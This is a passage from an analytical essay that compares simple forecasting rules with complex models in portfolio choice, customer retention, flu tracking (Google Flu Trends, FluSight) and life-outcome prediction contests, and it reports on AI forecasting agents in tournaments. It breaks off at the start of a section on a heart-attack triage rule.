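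Yuan and Zhou also found that they could do considerably better by adding new information. Machine-learning models can use many facts about each company to pick stocks to buy and to sell short. When Yuan and Zhou combined equal division with portfolios chosen this way, its annual Sharpe ratio for 1997 to 2020 rose from 0.52 to 1.04 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and to 1.26 with a three-layer neural network. Without the smallest companies, the best result fell to 1.08. They warn that such profits tend to shrink over time. Even so, the result is evidence against any general claim that investors should ignore information. The fifty-year-old arguments about estimation error apply when investors have too little data for the number of quantities they want to estimate, and the company data evidently contained information that past returns did not.

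An investor can also reduce the number of quantities to estimate by holding fewer assets. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) notes that in practice every added asset brings more parameters to estimate and can hurt results out of sample, although in theory a wider choice of assets can only help.

### Customers who have gone quiet

A firm that sends out catalogues wants to know which past customers will buy again. In the 1910s, American catalogue companies dropped anyone who had bought nothing for twelve months. This is an example of the hiatus rule, which predicts that a customer will buy again if and only if their last purchase falls within a set period. It ignores how often the customer bought and how much they spent.

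In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested the hiatus rule against the Pareto/NBD model, which assumes that customers buy at random intervals around their own typical rates and at some point stop for good. The model uses the date of the last purchase and the number of purchases. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which studies a related rule for flu forecasts, summarises the results. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm said they used a nine-month limit. The researchers fitted the model to the first half of the purchase records and left the managers' limit unchanged. The hiatus rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, compared with 27% for the model, and 17% of the clothing firm's customers, compared with 25%. For an online CD retailer, the two had equal error. The model was better at forecasting total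 purchases across all customers, so a firm planning its stock might still prefer it.

Three firms are too few to support a general conclusion. Artinger, Kozodoi and colleagues (2018), in *Recency*, extended the test to 60 data sets, 24 from retail and the rest from areas such as hospital admissions, droughts, sport, banking and terrorism. They used the first half of each record to predict whether an event, such as a purchase or a hospital stay, would happen again in the second half. The hiatus rule had the highest average accuracy, ahead of random forests, logistic regression and two models of customer behaviour, but it was the best method in only 60% of the data sets. It worked poorly for the Eurovision Song Contest, where the date of a country's last victory matters much less than the order in which the singers appear.

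The rule's lead depended mainly on how little the other variables added. The size of a data set made no detectable difference to that lead, so scarce data do not seem to explain the rule's success. Its bias was small because it used the time since the last event, which was the most useful variable in 42 of the 60 sets and overlapped with the number of past events.

Random forests that used only this variable did about as well as those that used all of them, so the extra information can't have done the forests much harm. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Artinger and colleagues scored each method by averaging its accuracy on customers who came back and its accuracy on those who didn't, but had each model predict a return only when its estimated probability reached 50%. If 10% of customers return and a model puts every customer's chance below 50%, it is right about 90% of customers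 but scores only 50%. The researchers say the overall pattern was the same when they chose the best cut-off for each method. They also used logistic regression without any protection against overfitting, so its worse performance shows little about how a well-tuned version would have done.

### Take-the-best and regression

Take-the-best compares two options on one clue at a time, in an order based on data. Wang and colleagues define a clue's validity as C/(C + W), where C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions it gives when the two options differ on it. Suppose attendance differs in 60 of 100 pairs of schools, and the school with lower attendance has the higher dropout rate in 45 of those 60. The validity of attendance is then 45/60, or 0.75. Take-the-best ranks its clues by validity, and if the two schools don't differ on any of them, the choice is random.

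Take-the-best calculates each clue's validity separately and ignores how the clues are related. Attendance and test scores may largely reflect the same thing, and multiple regression is meant to allow for that overlap when it weighs them. With nine clues, regression has to estimate 45 variances and covariances among the clues, plus each clue's relation to the outcome. This explains why, in the 20 real tasks, take-the-best had its largest lead when there were few cases for each clue. Its errors came mainly from bias, while the regression's came more from variance, which falls as cases accumulate.

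Take-the-best has no more bias than the best linear model when the weights fall steeply, as in the earlier example. The same is true under dominance, when one school looks worse than the other on at least one clue and no better on any. Every set of weights with the right signs picks the same school in that case, so estimating the weights precisely doesn't help. A researcher can count how many pairs in a data set are of this kind before running the contest, so ecological rationality is a testable claim.

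### Discarding information or giving it less weight

The comparisons so far mostly set a rule that ignores some of the data against a model that trusts the data completely. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, point out that there are many possibilities in between. Statisticians use them routinely under the name of regularisation, which pulls a model's estimates towards some value chosen beforehand. For example, a regularised regression can choose its weights to minimise

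squared errors on past data + λ × (squared distance of the weights from their starting values).

When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights move towards their starting values, and at infinity the data have no effect on them. If the starting weights are all equal, the method is then a simple tally. In Bayesian terms, λ measures the strength of a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data. Parpart and colleagues prove, with somewhat different priors, that a Bayesian model can turn into either tallying or take-the-best when its prior becomes infinitely strong. In their simulations, models with priors of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme. They conclude that discarding information is never optimal, ignoring the effort of computing with it.

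The bakery example shows why. Suppose the baker and her assistant combine their forecasts, giving his a weight of a and hers 1 − a. The squared bias is then 4(1 − a)² and the variance is a² × 90/n. With ten days of sales, the best value of a is 4/13, and the error falls to 2.8, compared with 4 for her habit and 9 for his average. With thirty days, the best value is 4/7 and the error is 1.7, compared with 4 for her habit and 3 for his average. The best mixture has a smaller error than either forecast alone, however many days they have recorded.

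But to find the best mixture, the baker must know how large her bias is, and she can estimate it only from the same few days of sales. With ten days of data, any weight below 62% on the assistant's forecast improves on her habit, so she can miss the best weight by a wide margin and still do better. With two days, the weight has to be below 16%, and a fifty-fifty split would have an error of 12, three times that of her habit. So the less data a forecaster has, the more easily using the data can make the forecast worse.

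This problem has also appeared in portfolio studies. One of the models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested moved each asset's estimated return between 31% and 66% of the way towards a common value. It still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division in five of the six data sets they report, because the remaining errors were large enough to produce extreme portfolios. Yuan and Zhou got better results by mixing equal division with a portfolio chosen only to minimise risk, which doesn't require estimates of expected returns. With 30 years of data for each estimate, the mixture had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.73 with five assets and 0.92 with twenty, compared with 0.54 and 0.72 for equal division. The advantage fell to 0.03 with fifty assets and disappeared with a hundred. Shorter estimation periods did not produce these gains.

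There is still good support for the claim that a fixed rule can beat the models people actually fit when there is little data for the number of things to estimate, but little for the broader claim that ignoring information is good in itself. Gigerenzer's explanation in terms of bias and variance supports only the narrower claim, which Parpart and colleagues don't dispute. A later paper, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020), builds on it by using tallying and take-the-best as the starting points of larger models. The heuristic guides the predictions while data are scarce and gradually loses influence as data accumulate.

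Change can also favour a simple rule. If the baker's true average falls to 47 after a supermarket opens nearby, her habit is off by only 1, while the assistant's average of the past thirty days is off by 3 on the first morning. A longer history would make his average steadier but not more accurate. He would do better to ignore the older days, so leaving out data can help even when there is plenty of it.

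Choosing the rule also takes information. The managers' nine-month limit needed no fitting in the test, but it presumably reflected years of watching customers come back or disappear. On Parpart and colleagues' account, it was a strong prior that happened to suit those firms. Artinger and colleagues recommend the hiatus rule to practitioners who are reasonably confident that the time since the last event matters a great deal in their field, and more complex methods to everyone else. A new firm without that experience would have to test both on its own customers, which requires some past data.

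## Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

A new virus makes old flu records misleading. The best-known comparison between a large model and a simple rule in such conditions involved Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States.

### Forty-five searches out of fifty million

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, collects weekly figures from selected doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. These figures are reliable but slow, because gathering and checking them takes time. Google can see searches such as "flu remedies" immediately, but they include searches by healthy people and miss people with flu who never search. In 2009 Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the CDC combined the two sources, as described in *Forecasting and nowcasting*, part of the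 online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. They compared the volume of 50 million search terms with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and, without using medical knowledge, kept the 45 terms that seemed to predict those figures best. They then used a linear formula to estimate current flu visits from the current volume of these searches.

In a test on the 2007–8 season, Google Flu Trends' estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. This means that the estimates rose and fell with those figures, but they could still have been far too high or too low. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

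In 2009 Google Flu Trends failed to predict the swine flu outbreak. Bit by Bit describes the error as a large overestimate, caused by frightened people searching more. Katsikopoulos and colleagues plot the estimates week by week and show that they were too low in the summer of 2009. Their plot is better evidence than the book's description, and it is consistent with their explanation that Google had fitted the model to years when flu was common in winter and rare in summer.

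Google responded by increasing the number of search variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. *Nature* reported in February 2013 that Google's figure was more than double the CDC's, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, 2014). Google's engineers asked whether their model was too simple, revised it in 2013 and 2014, and shut it down in 2015.

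News reports about flu may have inflated the estimates by leading healthy people to look it up. Google's search engine probably contributed too. In 2011 it apparently began suggesting related terms to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which increased health searches without an increase in flu. Outsiders could not check these explanations properly, because Google never published the search terms it used to make the estimates.

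### A rule with nothing to fit

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with what they call the recency heuristic. If pₜ is the predicted share of flu-related visits in week t, and oₜ₋₁ is the share that the CDC reported for the week before, the rule is

pₜ = oₜ₋₁.

The rule predicts that the percentage of visits for flu will be the same this week as last week, so it has no weights or other quantities to estimate. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error (the average size of its misses, ignoring direction) was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule was closer in most weeks in each of the ten regions that the CDC monitors. Google's first revision did not reduce its error, which was still 0.38 after 2009.

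People who retell this result seldom mention the third method in the comparison, a linear regression. It multiplied last week's figure by one number and added another, and the researchers re-estimated both numbers every week. Its errors were nearly identical to the rule's, so the result is not evidence against fitting models to data. Both methods did well because last week's figure is a very good guide to this week's.

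The CDC also corrects its figures after first publishing them, and the main comparison used the corrected figures. A forecaster at the time would have had only the initial reports. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis with the initial reports, the regression had a slightly lower mean error than the rule.

| Method, using initial reports | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Mean percentage error |
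|---|---|---|
| Regression on last week's figure | 0.24 | 12% |
| Recency rule | 0.27 | 13% |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.42 | 20% |
| Always predicting zero | 1.94 | 100% |

In the median week, however, the regression's error was 20% larger than the rule's. Since its average error was lower, it must have avoided some of the rule's biggest misses. The rule's error was 47% below Google's on the corrected figures and 36% below it on the initial ones. We can't attribute the whole difference between those percentages to the corrections, because initial reports are missing for long stretches of three summers, when flu is rare and errors tend to be small.

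### Whether the test was fair

The CDC releases each week's figure on the following Friday. The rule can therefore estimate the current week on that Friday, one day before the week ends. Google's archive contains the final estimate for each week, presumably from Saturday, so the rule had no advantage in timing.

But Google updated its estimate every day. If an official checked on a Tuesday, the rule would have to rely on a CDC figure for the week before last. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the rule only at the point in the week when its data were most recent. A more basic problem is that the rule needs the CDC's reports as input, while Google built its system to anticipate them. Nobody could use the rule in a country that publishes no regular flu figures.

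American officials did have the reports, so Google's estimates were useful to them only if they added information. By that standard, the system also did badly against other simple methods. According to Bit by Bit, a 2010 study found that the system was not much better than extending a straight line through the two latest CDC figures, and Lazer's group later found periods in which it was worse.

To find out whether the searches were useful at all, which these comparisons can't show, researchers have to add search data to the official figures and see whether the error falls. Lazer's group combined Google's estimates with CDC data, and in 2015 Yang, Santillana and Kou published ARGO, a model that estimates current flu from both earlier CDC reports and search volumes. Bit by Bit concludes that both groups avoided the two main faults of Google's system, its weak performance against a simple baseline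 and its loss of accuracy over time. The searches evidently contained useful information, and Google's mistake was to rely on them without the latest official figure.

### Simplicity or adaptability

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the comparison with four commentaries. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts that the rule beat Google but argues that it won because it adapts quickly when the average level of flu changes, and that its simplicity mattered little.

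Suppose flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits on average, and each week's figure varies randomly around that average by about 0.2 percentage points (a variance of 0.04). A model with the correct average has an expected squared error of 0.04. The rule has an expected squared error of 0.08, because it carries over last week's random movement as well as missing this week's. Then the average jumps to 3%, and the model's developers don't notice. The model's expected squared error rises to 1.04 and stays there, while the rule's rises to 1.08 for one week and then returns to 0.08. The rule is less accurate in calm periods, but it recovers from any lasting jump within a week.

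One result from Katsikopoulos and colleagues supports Castle. They also tested a rule that predicts each week will match the same week a year earlier. That rule is just as simple and also has nothing to estimate, but its mean absolute error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's. If the recency rule had succeeded because it was simple, the yearly rule should have done well too.

Castle adds that the recency rule "cannot hope to forecast" while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If weekly cases go from 100 to 200 to 400, the rule predicts 200 for the third week, and its predictions will be half the true figure for as long as cases keep doubling. A one-off jump, by contrast, causes a large error in only one week.

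Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, answer with a second rule, which they call trend-recency. It predicts that the latest change will repeat itself. Both rules are special cases of a formula that K. C. Green had proposed independently:

pₜ = oₜ₋₁ + a(oₜ₋₁ − oₜ₋₂).

With a = 0 this is the original rule, and with a = 1 it is trend-recency. Values in between add part of the latest change to the prediction. In the example of doubling cases, trend-recency predicts 300 for the third week, which is still too low but much closer than the original rule's prediction. Trend-recency does worse at the peak. If cases go from 300 to 400 and then level off, it predicts 500, while the original rule correctly predicts 400.

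Accounting for trends made only a modest difference on the same weeks of flu data. The original rule had a mean absolute error of 0.198, and the best value of a would have reduced it by 13%, to 0.172. By percentage error, trend-recency was worse than the original rule. These figures are averages over eight years that include many quiet weeks, so they are weak evidence about the explosive growth that worried Castle. The reply's only evidence on such growth comes from Austria, where a magazine reported that a simple rule based on the steepest recent trend had forecast COVID-19 cases better than the government's expert team. That rule followed the trend, as Castle's argument would require.

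The two sides also disagree about overfitting. Castle thinks modellers can control it by keeping only variables that pass a very strict statistical test. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a threshold of 0.0001, only about one would pass by chance. The reply to Castle is that Google had cut 50 million search terms down to 45 and its model still failed. At Castle's threshold, about 5,000 out of 50 million irrelevant terms would pass, so Google would have needed a far stricter one. Even a stricter test would not remove a search term that really did follow the flu at first but stopped when people's habits changed.

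Wider comparisons are also inconclusive. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which the errors of complex forecasting methods were on average 27% larger than those of simple ones. Castle cites the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series. The winner was a complex combination of a neural network and a traditional smoothing method.

The authors respond to her main point by distinguishing adaptability, a property of a single model, from ecological rationality, which concerns the choice of a model for a situation. They treat her analysis of the sudden jump as a useful account of where their rule works. This concedes a good deal, because if the rule works by following change quickly, a complex model that also does so might beat it. The failure of one poorly maintained model is no reason to expect otherwise. The stable-world principle needs evidence from complex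 models that use up-to-date figures.

### A flat line as the opponent

Since 2013 the CDC has run FluSight, a yearly challenge in which research teams submit flu forecasts every week during the season. The teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't choose a method with hindsight. They also have to look further ahead than Google did. Moss, in *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, says the recency rule's one-week lead is too short to prepare a response to an outbreak, but he considers the rule a useful baseline for judging other models.

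FluSight also uses the latest weekly figure as a baseline for judging forecasts. Teams now forecast hospital admissions for each state several weeks ahead, giving ranges as well as a central figure. The baseline extends the latest figure as a flat line, with a range based on past variation. The main score penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. A model's relative score is its penalty divided by the baseline's, so a score below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

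*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis and colleagues, 2024) and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* report how many models did so. The last column gives the rank of the CDC's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts into one.

| Season | Models scored | Models that beat the flat line | Rank of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 (26%) | 2nd |
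| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 (67%) | 5th |
| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 2nd |

In 2021–22 hospital admissions were a new target for the challenge, and teams had few past figures to learn from. Most would have made better forecasts by repeating the latest figure. In each of the next two seasons, about two-thirds of the models beat that method. We would expect this if complex models need data to be useful, although some seasons are also harder to forecast than others. In 2023–24 only UMass-flusion, which draws on several sources of flu data, beat the ensemble.

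Papers by two of the teams give a partial picture of 2024–25. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the Influpaint model ranked 11th out of 36, with a relative score of 0.71. At least eleven models therefore clearly beat the flat line, with penalties at least 29% lower. In *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, Redman and Mullany (2026) report that their model did worse than the baseline over the whole season. It was accurate when admissions began to rise and when they were falling, but it greatly overestimated the peak. Trend-recency also overestimates when it extends a rise that is about to stop.

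A hospital planner who accepts that good models beat the flat line still has to pick one before the season starts, and past rankings are an unreliable guide. The year before its success, Influpaint ranked 20th out of 27, with a relative score of 1.10, worse than the baseline. Hines, Mathis and colleagues studied ten seasons up to 2024–25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) and found that no type of model was consistently best. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, so it is the safer choice. But ensembles are harder to explain than single models, as Moss acknowledges, whereas anyone can understand and check the flat line.

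Ensembles also have trouble with sudden changes. In 2023–24 the middle range of the CDC's ensemble, which should contain the outcome half the time, missed both the rise in admissions in November and the fall in January. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) again reported that forecasts had become less accurate when admissions changed quickly. A forecast that repeats last week's figure cannot predict such changes, which are what a hospital most needs to know about when deciding when to call in extra staff.

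## Predicting children's lives and world events

Last week's flu figure is a good guide to this week's because a country's flu rate rarely changes much in seven days. Welfare offices and courts, however, need forecasts for individual people, often years ahead. In 2017 a team led by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik held an open contest to find out how well anyone could make such forecasts.

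### The Fragile Families Challenge

The contest drew on the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data when each child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, from parents and later also from teachers and the children. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, contestants also received six outcomes at age fifteen. Two concerned the child (school grades and "grit", or perseverance), two the household (eviction and material hardship), and two the main caregiver (losing a job and taking part in job training). Contestants had to predict these outcomes for the other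 half, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, even the best score for grades, 0.19, corresponds to a typical error only 10% smaller than that from predicting the average. If predicting the average grade for everyone typically misses by 0.65 of a grade point, the best model misses by about 0.59.

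An R² of 0.05 is harder to interpret for an event such as eviction, which only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 families will lose their homes. A model with an R² of 0.05 might assign a risk of 22% to 100 families and about 4% to the other 900. If both figures are right, 22 of the 100 families will lose their homes, compared with 6 in a random hundred. The other 38 evictions will be among the 900 families with the lower predicted risk.

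The organisers also had an expert choose four variables for a simple regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate. Although the teams used very different methods, for every outcome the predictions of even the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the actual outcomes. This makes it hard to blame the poor results on any one team or technique.

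The results suggest a low ceiling on what anyone could predict from these data with the methods of the time. They don't show that people would have done better, because no teacher or social worker made predictions. They don't support heuristics either, because the benchmark was a regression with weights fitted to the data, and it was narrowly outperformed. *Large language models predict cognition and education* did include a comparison with experts. Language models used essays by people born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, and did about as well as expert assessment or better. A new kind of data may therefore help where more survey questions do not, but the sample was a single generation of British pupils.

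### Why lives are hard to predict

In a follow-up study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for reasons by interviewing 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and each family's main interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the grade.

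Some of the causes of the children's outcomes arose after the data ended at age nine. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 for a boy called Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. Bella had a settled early childhood, but her father later died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of high school.

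Other causes were present earlier, but the survey had missed them or recorded them crudely. When Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning. Lola's grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, compared with a predicted 2.71.

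Lundberg and colleagues could not find a small set of extra survey questions that would have improved the predictions much, and every added question makes the model harder to fit. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors already allowed about two million combinations. With 12,942 such factors, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, and the contestants had outcomes for at most 2,121 families to learn from.

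The interviews are also limited because people explain their lives after they know how things turned out. Some children keep up their grades after a father's death, and a model would need data on how often that happens before it could use such a death to predict grades. The interviews are good evidence that the records left out important things, but weaker evidence that recording those things would have made the predictions much better.

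### More outcomes and more people

To check whether the six outcomes the organisers chose were unusually difficult to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

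A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But a regression on a single variable usually did almost as well. The median gain from the extra modelling was 0.01, and for household income there was no gain to two decimal places. For height, the best single variable, the child's sex, gave only 0.33, but a two-variable model that added the child's height percentile at age nine also reached 0.62. The figures are provisional, because the researchers have so far used only half of the families and plan to repeat the analysis on the rest.

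The predictions could also have been poor because the data covered too few families. A contest in the Netherlands tested this by asking researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict* that 147 researchers worked with a detailed survey, and some also used government registers covering the whole population. The registers recorded income, work, housing and family ties, in most cases back to the mid-1990s. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table.

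| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of new parents it identified | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Part of the survey model's lead arises because new parents made up 22% of its sample but only 15% of the register population, and a rarer outcome lowers F1. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues put the survey model at 0.63, too close to the register model's 0.59 to call it better. Still, having data on four thousand times as many people gave the register model no advantage, and its accuracy had almost stopped improving after the first 100,000. A language model and another neural network built to process life histories as sequences each scored 0.57, slightly below the winning combination of decision trees.

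The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child, information that tax offices don't collect. A regression on that answer alone had an F1 of 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries did no better. The winner scored 0.76. The difference may exaggerate what the other variables added, because the regression predicted a birth only when the probability reached 50%, while several teams had tuned their cut-offs to maximise F1.

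Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining error was due to luck. They simulated couples who differ in how soon they conceive, pregnancies that end in miscarriage, and contraception that fails. Even a model that knew everyone's age, partnership status and firm intentions would reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below that, and the difference could come from missing facts, poor methods, or luck in other parts of life, such as finding a partner or losing a job.

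Complex models gained little in both contests, but the results are weak support for the stable-world principle. Although people's lives are not stable, the organisers tested the models on people from the same years as those they had learned from, so the models never had to cope with a changed world. Cantrell and colleagues expect models in actual use to do worse because they will face such change. The main limit on the contest models was how much people with similar records differ from one another. The Dutch registers offered plentiful data and no change between training and test, but the forecasts were still mediocre. Complex algorithms may work best when conditions are stable and data are plentiful, but those conditions don't guarantee that an algorithm works well.

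### Whether such forecasts should decide anything

Some critics conclude that officials should not base decisions on these forecasts at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines "predictive optimization" as systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and the prediction determines how an institution treats them. One of its examples is COMPAS, the program used in the Loomis case.

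Wang, Kapoor and colleagues start from the promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. They say the same flaws recur across applications, can't easily be fixed with better technology, and cancel the promised benefits. They would therefore treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. In their 2022 draft they called the systems "presumptively illegitimate", while in the version published in 2024 they argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". The later wording is harder to answer, because a county that bought a program for its accuracy can't dismiss evidence that it is inaccurate by saying it doesn't share the critics' moral standards.

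The contests on life outcomes support the part of the argument about accuracy. An accurate forecast can also be of little use. A county that learns a family will probably lose its home still doesn't know whether a rent subsidy, a lawyer or a job would prevent that.

The best reply is that the county has to decide somehow, and a caseworker who replaces the model has to make forecasts too. Lundberg and colleagues' account of error applies to any forecaster, human or machine. If families with identical records end up very differently, a caseworker who sees only the record can't tell them apart either. She can do better only if she knows something that isn't in the record, and Meehl would ask how often her exceptions had proved right. A low R² is therefore a reason to rely less on all forecasts, not to prefer human ones. Lundberg and colleagues note that in bail decisions, by one estimate, a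 model improves considerably on judges.

The strength of this reply depends on how the institution uses the forecast. Suppose the county can afford rent subsidies for 100 of the 1,000 families. If it uses the model's list, the subsidies reach 22 families who would otherwise lose their homes, compared with 6 if it held a lottery. If a landlord uses the same list to reject tenants, he turns away 78 families who would never have faced eviction. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, but wrongly denying a family a home does more harm than spending money on a subsidy it didn't need.

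The county could also allocate subsidies without a lottery or a predictive model, by helping every family that is already behind on its rent. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for judging these systems as policy interventions instead of by predictive accuracy alone. On that view, the county should compare what happens to families with and without the model. This partly agrees with Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, because it allows such systems in principle but still requires the developer to prove that one does some good.

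### Language models against human forecasters

Political and economic events seem even less suited to algorithms than children's lives. Entrants in forecasting tournaments predict, for example, whether any American state or EU country will restrict the building of data centres by September, but they don't have a thousand similar cases from which to calculate a rate.

People differ greatly in how well they predict world events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

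Their new rivals are general-purpose language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking an agent built by FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had split the work among three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the probability at 7%, because a treatment would have to be invented, pass its trials and come into wide use by then.

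AI caught up with human forecasters quickly. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, announced an ongoing comparison between AI models, its users and a selected group of Pro Forecasters. The professionals were still ahead, but Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its users by April 2026 and the professionals by the middle of 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly renewed set of questions. On 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs finished second and fifth, and people finished third and fourth.

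"Level" here means statistically indistinguishable, as *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains. A comparison can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too few questions to detect one. Despite having a stake in the technology, the author considers the cup results closer to an exhibition than to a strict head-to-head test. Three of the top five places are harder to attribute to luck than a single win would be, but the cup was open to all, so the result doesn't settle whether AI has passed the Pro Forecasters. Top human forecasters also use AI for research, so the human results partly reflect AI assistance.

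Trading profits are weaker evidence. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. When many people make risky bets, a few will do very well by chance, and we seldom hear from those who lost money.

AI developers can restrict a model to information from before some past event, have it forecast that event, change its instructions and try again. People can't learn this way. Kahneman and Klein said that experts need prompt feedback to develop trustworthy intuition, but a human forecaster may wait a year for it. Repeated testing on past events risks data snooping, as does testing portfolio rules on old share prices, but tournament questions about the future guard against it.

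Officials most need answers to conditional questions, such as whether a family will keep its home if the county pays part of the rent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the author expected gradual improvement. They would not guess how AI now compares with an average smart person on these questions, but thought it was still behind the top superforecasters. Mantic, another AI forecasting company, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

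### What the tournaments mean for the stable-world principle

Gigerenzer wrote that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations, and the tournament results are consistent with that. Algorithms still have a much larger lead over people at chess than at forecasting politics. Tournament questions are also well defined, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, though they concern an unstable world. But complex algorithms have matched some of the best human forecasters, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that they are of little use under uncertainty.

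Gigerenzer's bolder claim, that no evidence shows complex models beating simple rules under uncertainty, is still open, because these results compare machines with people rather than with simple rules. To test it, the organisers would need to score a simple rule on the same questions, such as always predicting no change, like the flat line in the CDC's flu challenge. Such a rule might do quite well on political questions, since many are about whether something unusual will happen by a deadline.

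Language models won a tournament on world events but did no better than decision trees at predicting Dutch births. One likely reason is that the tournament agents could look things up. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The models in the Dutch contest had no data from after 2020, and those in the Fragile Families Challenge had no record that Charles, whose grades they had to predict, had moved to the basement. Google Flu Trends similarly did not use the latest official figures in its estimates. If this explanation is right, recent information about the particular case can matter more for prediction than how stable the world is.

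The two kinds of contest are also scored differently. A cup ranks forecasters against one another, so the winner may still be wrong often, while R² measures how much of the variation a model can predict. No superforecasters took part in the Fragile Families Challenge, so we don't know whether they would have done better than an R² of 0.2 on grades.

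## A three-question rule for suspected heart attacks

A forecasting agent can read dozens of websites before it answers, but a doctor whose patient may be having a heart attack has to act quickly. She relies on what she sees, what the patient tells her and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In the mid-1980s, family doctors at a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan usually sent such patients to the coronary care unit, an intensive-care ward for people with heart problems, as a precaution.

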